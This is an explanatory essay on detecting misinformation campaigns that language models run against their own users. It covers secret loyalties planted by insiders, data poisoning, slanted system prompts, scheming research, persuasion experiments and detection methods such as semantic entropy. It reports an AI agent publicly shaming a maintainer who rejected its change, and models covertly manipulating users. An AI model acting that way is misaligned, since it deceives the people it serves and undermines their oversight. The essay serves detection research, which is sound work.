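# Detecting misinformation campaigns that a language model runs against its own users

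## What a misinformation campaign by a model is, and how it differs from error and misuse

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to write replies to prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, and many people now ask them questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Some of the answers are false. Most of these are probably mistakes, and some are falsehoods that the user requested. A model could also steer many of its users towards one false belief that none of them asked for, either because someone made it do so or as an unintended result of its training. Detecting such steering requires distinguishing it from mistakes and requested falsehoods, and a single answer rarely provides enough evidence to do that.

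An answer that Meta AI gave in July 2026 shows the difficulty. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, had picked 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them, and asked six chatbots two questions about each. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point. Le Point never ran such a report, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had circulated a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did mention, in the sixth paragraph of its answer, that it had found no official confirmation.

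An error would be enough to explain this. Meta AI had access to the web, where there were copies of the fake, and it treated the fake as real. But a user could also have wanted the falsehood. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* mentions ideological actors who ask a chatbot leading questions and then cite its reply to lend their claims credibility. Meta AI could also have been telling the story to everyone, including people who had only asked about French hospitals or asylum law, and telling them other falsehoods that favoured the same side.

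The text of the answer is the same in all three cases, but the answers other people got to other questions differ. NPR found that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. That fits error better than a campaign, though we can learn little about any one product from an average over six. The test also could not have revealed a bias towards those behind the stories, because every story came from one of three governments or their allies, so every failure favoured one of them. If the test had included some false stories hostile to those governments, it could have shown whether the mistakes fell evenly.

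### Misinformation, disinformation and campaigns

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the motive of the person spreading it. Disinformation means falsehoods that someone spreads knowingly and in order to deceive. Writers don't always keep the two terms separate. For example, *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) sorts covert influence by language models into ten categories, and one of them, "Disinformation and Bias", includes misinformation that a model merely states with high confidence.

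The usual definitions of a campaign assume that people run it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes, made by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. With a language model, it may be unclear whether there is an actor at all, so it is more useful to start from what an observer can count. A model-run campaign is repeated false or misleading output that pushes many users towards the same belief without their asking for it.

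The definition requires a pattern, so it excludes a single invented citation. It also requires that the false claims push users towards one belief. This excludes a chatbot that agrees with everybody, which drives users apart by giving left-wing users left-wing errors and right-wing users right-wing ones. The condition that users didn't ask for the falsehoods is harder to apply. Half of the questions in the NPR test assumed the false story was true ("why did this happen?"), but people ask such questions without wanting to hear lies, so a leading question doesn't count as a request for a false answer. If the model makes the false claim only when the user has already assumed it, though, the model is probably just agreeing with its users, and will probably agree as readily with users who assume the opposite.

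A model makes an ordinary error, and does not run a campaign, if it tells every user that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. It repeats a false belief to many people who did not ask for it, but the falsehood serves no aim. The model has learned a common misconception from text. Other ordinary errors include inventing a book title or naming last year's prime minister as the current one. The Great Wall claim benefits no side, and there is no set of other mistakes that leans the same way. To meet the definition, the errors must favor one side of a question across many claims and many ways of asking.

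### Whether a campaign needs an intention behind it

Some would prefer to include intent in the definition, for good reasons. In ordinary speech, a campaign is something that somebody runs. Its origin also affects what can be done about it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on models with hidden aims, distinguishes aims that an attacker inserted from aims that emerged by accident in training. An attacker has to interfere with the training process, which may leave traces in logs, data or code history. The threat of losing his career or freedom can deter him. He can also study the defenders' tests and prepare for them. None of this is true of a training process that produces hidden aims by accident. Investigators who treated the two cases alike might waste months looking for a culprit who does not exist, or trust a test that a real attacker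 had already learned to evade.

But nobody can observe a model's intention. Researchers have tried to catch models scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that their developers or users do not share. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) summarise complaints that some of these experiments encourage a model to play the part of an evil AI, and that some show only that a model can behave in a certain way when prompted, not that it tends to. If researchers cannot establish intention in a laboratory, where they have full control over the situation, a definition that depends on it would leave most real cases undecided. A user who comes away with a false belief is also equally misled whether or not the model intended it. Even Srivastav and colleagues, who name their subject "hidden intentions", accept that such behaviour may emerge without anyone intending it.

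It is better to establish the pattern first and look for its author afterwards. The arguments for intent all concern the response (whom to punish, what to repair, how far to trust a clean test result), so an investigator can consider them once a pattern has been found. The word "campaign" still sounds like an accusation, so anyone who publishes such a finding should also say whether anyone knows who is behind it.

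### Where a slant can enter

A slant is a measurable lean of a model's output towards one side of a question, whatever its cause. It can arise at several points between the first training run and the display of an answer.

The earliest is the training data. Models learn from vast collections of text, much of it from the open web, and views common in that text tend to become common in the output. In some languages, governments produce a good part of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles and puts state media's share of all web data at up to 17.8% for Uyghur. The effect seems to persist in finished products. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models write more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They acknowledge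 that this comparison is correlational, and countries differ in many other ways, so they also looked for state-coordinated text in open training collections and ran their own training experiments.

The next step is fine-tuning, a second, much smaller round of training that turns the raw model into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Raters may well prefer answers that tell them they are right. Srivastav and colleagues cite studies in which this training made models more persuasive when defending wrong claims, or too ready to mirror a user's beliefs. They also cite a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after it endorsed ideas such as hugging a cactus.

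A campaign can also come from the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the company running a product puts before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Changing it requires no training. The same paper cites reports of mental-health applications whose system prompts directed them to promote drug sales, and whose users were not told that this was advertising.

Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and a slant in the pages they retrieve can pass into the answer even if the model itself has none. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, DeepSeek's chatbot claimed that more than a third of the population had, and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. *The World as Viewed by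 136 Countries* reports that retrieval from state media aimed at foreigners makes a system's answers differ more from one language to another.

Some assistants save notes on a user and give them to the model in later conversations. On its own, this memory would mostly push each user further in the direction they were already going, which is the opposite of a campaign. But it makes a campaign harder to detect, because a slant may then reach only some users. Srivastav and colleagues describe work in which a model answered most users properly but subtly steered its advice to users who seemed vulnerable. An auditor who opens a new account sees only how the model answers users it has no notes on.

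### Who might be behind it

A side effect of training can look to the user just like a deliberate campaign, though possibly nobody planned it. A rater who rewards agreement isn't trying to promote a view on Ukraine, and much state media was presumably written for citizens long before chatbots were trained on it.

The developer is another possible source of a campaign, sometimes with a government's backing. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, against 24 percent for ten Western ones. It attributes the gap mainly to refusals on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal withholds a correction without asserting anything false, so the 53 percent includes responses that were not untrue. The pattern of refusals looks like a policy, but the figures cannot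 show whose policy it is.

The chatbot Uncensored AI comes closer to the pattern. *Mediafax's Ce este Uncensored AI*, which draws on work by NewsGuard and Euronews, reports that it falsely claimed the 2020 American presidential election was fraudulent, denied that Auschwitz had gas chambers, and asserted without evidence that the European Union may fix elections in its member states. These errors lean in the same direction across several subjects. But the product is advertised as a source of "unfiltered" information, and influencers use its answers to support their arguments, so a fair number of its users may be getting the answers they want. There is also no public proof that anyone tuned it to make these particular claims.

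An operator (a company that builds a product on somebody else's model) can introduce a slant through the system prompt, as the makers of the drug-selling applications did. An insider at the model's developer could do it more covertly. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists insiders among the main threats to model integrity, along with nation states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI systems.

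An insider or a state might plant a secret loyalty in a model. A model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this to the people who run, audit or use it. That actor is the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, treats this as a different danger from misbehaviour that emerges in training, because defenders can look for a specific beneficiary. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sets out the two dimensions along which the paper ranks such models. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from a single narrow trigger that the attacker chose to any context where the model judges that the principal's interests are at stake. The second is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one fixed act to whatever seems likely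 to help the principal.

A model can have a secret loyalty, which is a disposition, without running a campaign, which is a pattern of output, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a model that inserts one flaw into one kind of computer code when it sees a particular signal is secretly loyal, but it may never mislead an ordinary user. A model whose loyalty is active in every context and that can choose how to act on it could run a campaign, perhaps one with few repeated phrases to search for. The known examples of secret loyalty so far are narrow ones that researchers built for tests, as in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). A model that comes to favour its maker by accident, as may have happened when xAI's Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering, has a slant rather than a secret loyalty in this sense.

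Banerjee and Aarne regard systematic ideological bias as the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations can find it fairly easily. That is plausible for a model that praises one party in every other answer, but much less plausible for a slant that appears only in some contexts. Srivastav and colleagues found that detectors that did well under controlled conditions broke down when the behaviour was rare and its type wasn't known in advance.

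Outsiders can influence a model without access to its developer by polluting the text it takes in. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently less for human readers than to flood the training data of language models, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model. NewsGuard counts only 207 false claims in those articles. A single person can also pollute a model's sources. *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*, an article in The News, describes a reporter who published one invented claim about his own prowess at eating hot dogs, which leading chatbots were repeating within 24 hours. The hot-dog case is still a single error, whereas the Pravda network could produce a campaign because its falsehoods all serve one side.

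The last candidate is the model itself, with aims that it picked up in training and that no person chose.

### Why misuse leaves different evidence

In misuse, a user gets a model to produce falsehoods in order to deceive other people. OpenAI's report of 25 August 2026 describes an example. The company shut down a group of ChatGPT accounts that it traced, with high probability, to Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to avoid wording that might reveal their nationality. They used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and much of the material promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's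 website, 34 were copied from elsewhere, and the site's "sovereignty index" presented Russia favourably. Most of the posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The signs OpenAI could see were in the accounts and prompts: the language, the disguised location, the request to cover tracks, and one operator's repeated requests for Russian summaries of what the Telegram channels were doing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group whose members had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to stay hidden. In such cases the user knows the text is deceptive, the victims are people elsewhere reading social media, and banning the accounts stops that supply of text.

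None of this helps when the users are the targets. Someone who asks why a monastery burned, or whether soldiers overstayed their visas, is asking an ordinary question from an ordinary account. No common operator links these people, and there is nobody to ban. A system that scores accounts for suspicious behaviour would find nothing, however well it worked, because it monitors the users rather than the model. The evidence is in the answers, and mostly in comparisons between the answers given to thousands of unconnected people. A polluter such as the Pravda network falls between the two cases. It involves human deceivers, but they need no account with the chatbot's developer, and the developer sees only their effect on the output.

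### Whether a model has ever done this by itself

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a model running such a campaign without a human author. The closest to a systematic search is a study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who looked for real incidents of scheming and related behaviour in conversations that users had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Automated screening cut 3.4 million posts to 183,420. A second language model then scored those from 0 to 9, instructed to assume a mundane error when in doubt. After duplicates were removed, 698 incidents scored 5 or more. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence or minor behaviour.

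Only one reached 8. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and when the volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released the system prompt, which did not explicitly call for such a post. The incident is alarming, and it looks like a model trying to manipulate someone for a goal that no person had set. But it was a single attack, and its target was not the agent's user.

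That study reports no campaigns, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because it draws only on outputs that users noticed and thought odd enough to post. Users notice a blog post attacking a named person, but a slightly slanted answer about a petition in Taiwan looks ordinary to its reader, and only somebody who could compare many such answers would see the pattern. Srivastav and colleagues found all ten of their categories, including political manipulation, in publicly available models. They used five prompts per category, designed to bring the behaviour out, and they claim only that it exists. They do not estimate how often it occurs or whether it favours one side.

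The pro-government lean that Waight and colleagues measured better fits the description of a repeated pattern that many users meet without asking. However, it consists of favourable tone, which need not involve false statements. It also originates with people in the ministries that control the press, even if few of them were thinking of chatbots.

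## How much a slanted model changes what its users believe

Anyone who monitors a model for slant has to decide how small a slant to look for. Probably no model is perfectly even on every question, so a monitor that reacted to every slight slant would raise alarms constantly. A sensible target is the smallest slant that would change more minds than society should tolerate. Setting that target requires an estimate of how much a model's output changes its readers' beliefs. Researchers usually measure this by asking people how strongly they believe something before and after they talk to a model.

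In an early experiment, published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant, rather than a chatbot, suggested wording as they wrote, and the researchers had set up some versions of it to favour one side. Participants who used a slanted version were not told about the slant. They argued for the favoured side more often, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. Most later experiments have used models that argue much more forcefully.

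### Models that argue for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated it from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The two effects did not differ significantly in size with either version, so arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average. However, in the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against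 their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The harm a malicious instruction can do therefore depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

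Participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which a model told them about the deception and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. A company that discovered a campaign might be able to undo much of the damage in the same way. However, participants received this correction right after the falsehoods and had to complete the conversation, while a company's correction might arrive months later in an email that few users open.

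In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model failed to make the case at all. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

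Only 5.9 percent of the model's claims were now clearly false, down from 22.8 percent, so it must have produced the remaining 4.6-point effect largely by misleading people with true statements, choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Even without the accuracy instruction, the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. A monitor that checked claims one at a time would not have flagged most of the statements that changed these people's minds.

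Monitoring social media might not reveal a campaign either. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would publicly support it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by 9 points at most, and none of the increases was statistically significant. These were mock posts, and people may behave differently online. Still, the result suggests that a model could mislead many users who would never repeat the falsehood publicly.

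### Persuasion through facts, and its cost in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) found the same reliance on facts in a much larger study of ordinary politics. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points relative to people who had no such conversation. Of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models, concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

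Hause Lin and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 from experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiments as showing that the models persuaded voters effectively by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, language models became less accurate as they made more factual claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They also trained a separate model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. Using it made the open models they tested 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

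The falsehoods may have contributed little to the persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. If falsehoods are a by-product of making a model persuasive, a company that trains its model to be convincing could unintentionally increase them. They would also favour whichever side the model was arguing for, so a model with a slight lean could start to produce errors that looked like a deliberate campaign.

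### Manipulative language and changed minds

A model-run campaign resembles hidden persuasion more than open debate. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested hidden persuasion by Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered questions of public policy, investment or health. The model had a covert goal in two versions of the experiment. In one, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It probably understates the effect of a slanted model relative to balanced information.

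The study measures how often a model manipulates separately from how well the manipulation works. In the policy conversations, a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8 percent when it was not. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds. Among people who began on the opposite side of a policy question, 31 percent of the card readers switched sides, compared with 46 percent of those who talked to the model that had no instruction to manipulate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. The judge model was unreliable on borderline cases, where it agreed with human reviewers only 57 percent of the time, so the percentages of manipulative replies may be imprecise.

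The effect also varied with the subject. On investments, 62 percent of those who had favoured the other fund switched after talking to the model without manipulation instructions, compared with 35 percent of the card readers. On health supplements, that model did no better than the cards. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable about supplements, and the cards, written as reviews by other users, were unusually convincing.

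*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested questions closer to those people normally ask a chatbot. Its 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for advice on questions such as whether to start investing or whether mental-health apps work. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim that served the system's owner, some had one meant to benefit the user, and some had none. Belief in a related statement rose by 3.3 points on average, but the median change was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points, so a typical participant's belief hardly changed while a minority's changed a lot. The average pools all the versions, so it does not measure the effect of a harmful aim.

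The same study tested four existing tools for spotting manipulation, deception or persuasion in text. Only one tool's scores correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was weak, at 0.14. Models that tried to predict the change directly from the transcript did better, at 0.38 to 0.46. Together with the DeepMind results, this is a strong argument against defining a monitor's target by manipulative wording. A monitor that counted guilt trips would have rated one version of Gemini more than three times as bad as another, even though both were about equally effective at changing minds.

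People resist manipulation more when they can see it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people took advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective, and some of them saw labels naming its tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the model's objective than the other participants' beliefs did. In a pilot, the manipulation was so blatant that participants often recognised it unaided, so the researchers made the model subtler for the main study. A campaign as easy to recognise as the pilot's manipulation would presumably do less harm.

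### What one conversation cannot show

These experiments are weak evidence about the effect of a slight slant in everyday answers. Most participants talked in a single sitting to a model instructed to persuade them, and being in a study gave them a reason to pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up long, information-heavy political discussions outside a survey. That concern matters less when users want an answer to a question they asked, but they may read two sentences and leave. The participants in the conspiracy experiments all started out undecided, and people with firm views may be harder to persuade. These differences suggest that one ordinary slanted answer has a smaller effect than the experiments found.

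Repetition could make the effect larger. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might see the same slant dozens of times and come to trust the chatbot. Shen and colleagues list repeated exposure as an open question, and apparently no one has published an experiment in which people receive slightly slanted answers for weeks and researchers then measure their beliefs.

The closest evidence is indirect. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and that frequent users were harder to persuade. Familiarity with chatbots may protect people, or sceptical people may use chatbots more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If a user reads a second slanted answer before the effect of the first has worn off, the effects could add up, but nobody seems to have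 tested this.

### From belief shifts to numbers of people

A hypothetical example shows what these results imply for a monitor. Suppose that 10 million people each ask a chatbot one question about a topic, that 1 percent of them get a slanted answer, and that the answer persuades one in ten of those who get it. Then 100,000 people see the slant and 10,000 change their minds. In general, the number of changed minds is

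people asking × share of answers with the slant × share of readers persuaded.

The last factor is the least certain, and the experiments mostly report average shifts in points, not numbers of people persuaded. If beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved by the same amount, a shift of 9.4 points would carry everyone who started between 40.6 and 50 past the midpoint, which is 9.4 percent of people. By this rough estimate, a nine-minute conversation with a model that is trying to persuade would move about one person in ten across the midpoint. The share would be higher if most people started near the middle and lower if they had already taken sides.

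A single answer is more like a short text than like a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o. Conversations were 2.9 points, or 41 percent, more effective than the message, which means the message had an effect of about 7 points. An answer that only leans toward one side probably has a smaller effect, and the 1 percent in some rows of the table is a guess.

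| Hypothetical case | People asking | Answers with the slant | Readers persuaded | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 million | 1% | 10% | 10,000 |
| Rarer slant | 10 million | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Weaker slant | 10 million | 1% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Smaller topic | 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| Weak slant in every answer | 10 million | 100% | 1% | 100,000 |

In the bottom row, a mild lean in every answer changes ten times as many minds as the starting case, although no single answer would look alarming. Slants from training data or a system prompt could easily take this form.

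The total also depends on how long the effect lasts and how many questions each person asks. If the number of people persuaded falls in proportion to the average effect, about 4,000 of the 10,000 are still persuaded after a month. If each person asks ten questions instead of one, and each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being slanted, the share who see at least one slanted answer rises from 1 percent to 9.6 percent. If one in ten of them is persuaded, that makes about 96,000 people. This is probably an overestimate, because those users also get about nine sound answers, some of which may undo the effect.

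The direction of the slant also matters. If 1 percent of answers favour one side and another 1 percent favour the other, the model misleads 20,000 people in the starting case, but about as many move each way, so overall opinion stays where it was. We would expect this from ordinary error. A monitor for campaigns should therefore measure the difference between the two shares. The total is a concern for whoever is responsible for accuracy.

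Rearranging the formula gives the smallest slant a monitor must be able to detect, but somebody first has to choose how many changed minds are too many. That is a political judgement, which experiments can't settle. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If the limit is 1,000 people and 10 million ask about a topic, the monitor must catch a net slant in 0.1 percent of answers if one reader in ten is persuadable, or in 1 percent if only one in a hundred is. If 100,000 people ask and one in ten is persuadable, the figure rises to 10 percent. It makes sense to watch the most popular topics most closely, though finding one slanted answer in a thousand takes a very large sample of conversations.

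## Testing whether a single false claim is a mistake

An investigation into a suspected campaign usually starts when somebody notices a single false claim. Before collecting thousands of conversations, an investigator can test that claim with little effort by asking the question again, rewording it and, with enough access, examining what happened inside the model as it answered. These tests can often show that the model made the claim up, but they seldom prove that it was deceiving the user.

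### Why models make mistakes, and how often

Researchers call a model's fluent false statements hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. To produce only true statements, it would have to be able to tell them from false ones, so where it can't, it will sometimes produce false ones. For example, an obscure person's birthday follows no rule, so a model that has barely seen the date in its training text can't tell it from the 364 wrong ones.

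Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 percent sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more than 50 percent sure. If the test deducted three points, the model would need to be more than 75 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of existing benchmarks rather than add more hallucination tests to them.

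Better models will still hallucinate sometimes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives a minimum rate of hallucination for models that predict text well, even under ideal conditions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Some errors also lean in one direction without anyone intending it. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) cites models that mentioned ravioli and whiskey in response to Arabic prompts, apparently because Western text dominates their training data.

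A model may invent a citation because it lacks the knowledge or because training rewarded it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. The paper tries to separate them by comparing questions that have an obscure but real answer with questions that have no answer. The model has about the same lack of knowledge in both cases, but the honest reply is different.

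Recent models make fewer mistakes than their predecessors but still make many. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, correctly answered 70.2 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified, up from about 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On questions with false premises, which resemble the leading questions in NPR's test, Mythos Preview scored 80 percent for honesty, compared with 76 percent for Opus 4.6.

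Some models answer factual questions much more accurately with web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that, among slightly older models, Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6 percent of questions right from memory and 73.2 percent of a separate set right with search. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4 and 83.8 percent.

An admission of ignorance lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does, so these percentages do not show how often the models said something false. Published "hallucination rates" depend on which questions are counted. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 30 percent of all questions but 75 percent of those it did not answer correctly. Test designers also pick hard questions, so everyday conversations probably contain fewer errors. But a popular chatbot answers so many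 questions that even a low error rate produces many wrong answers, and anyone looking for a suspicious one will find it.

### Repeating the question

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the suspect claim was a guess, a second attempt will probably produce a different guess. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such guesses confabulations when they are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details, such as the random seed used to choose words, can change them. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

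Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. The investigator first asks the question several times in separate conversations (Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers for short questions). A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each logically implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The entropy is

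H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i and ln is the natural logarithm. The main version of the method also uses the probability that the model assigned to each answer. Outsiders often can't see those probabilities, but simply counting the answers worked about as well.

Suppose a chatbot says that a town's bridge opened in 1890, which is false, and an investigator asks for the date ten times.

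| Answer | Times given | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1905 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1912 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.03 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten gave different years. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would score 2.30 even if they all said 1890. A score of 1.03, with three incompatible dates, suggests that the model has not learned when the bridge opened.

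Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, and its average AUROC was 0.79. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.69. Semantic entropy may detect guesses better than its score suggests, because the wrong answers included consistent errors that it is not designed to catch.

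Chatbots mostly write paragraphs that contain many claims. To test such claims, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. The entropy of these answers, averaged over the questions, identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. An investigator could use the same procedure to find the one suspect sentence in a long answer.

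The entropy score needs a baseline. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) found that how well individual detection scores performed varied widely between models and datasets. Its method therefore compares each new score with scores from questions the model is known to answer correctly. Suppose there are 99 such questions and four of them score at least as high as the suspect claim. The p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 99) = 0.05, so a score this high would be unusual for a question the model can answer. The method combines the p-values from several scores and limits how often it flags correct answers.

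A high score can still mislead. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method counted these as different meanings and wrongly reported a confabulation. An occasional slant could also look like guesswork. If nine of ten answers are correct and one is false, the entropy is 0.33, whether the false answer was a slip or part of a pattern. An investigator should therefore read the answers as well as the score. Guesses tend to vary, as the three dates for the bridge do, whereas a slanted model would be more likely to repeat the same falsehood.

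A low score for a false claim means only that the model repeats it consistently. The model may have learned a common misconception, like the one about the Great Wall, or it may make the same reasoning error every time. It may also be following a system prompt that instructs it to make the claim. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address models that systematically mislead their users, because this has a different cause from guessing. Repeating the question can show that a claim is probably an invention, but it cannot distinguish a sincere error from a deliberate falsehood.

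### Comparing the claim with neutral answers

If the model repeats the claim, the investigator can check whether it gives the true answer under other conditions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a large test around this idea in *The MASK Benchmark*. They call a model inaccurate if its belief is false, and they say it lies if its statement contradicts its belief and is meant to convince somebody. Philosophers may dispute whether a language model believes anything, so the researchers define a belief practically, as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie.

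Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. The researchers also ask the model about the fact three times in a neutral way. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, they add two related questions to check whether the answers are consistent. A judge model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers contradict one another, the researchers conclude that the model has no belief on the subject and do not count its statement as a lie.

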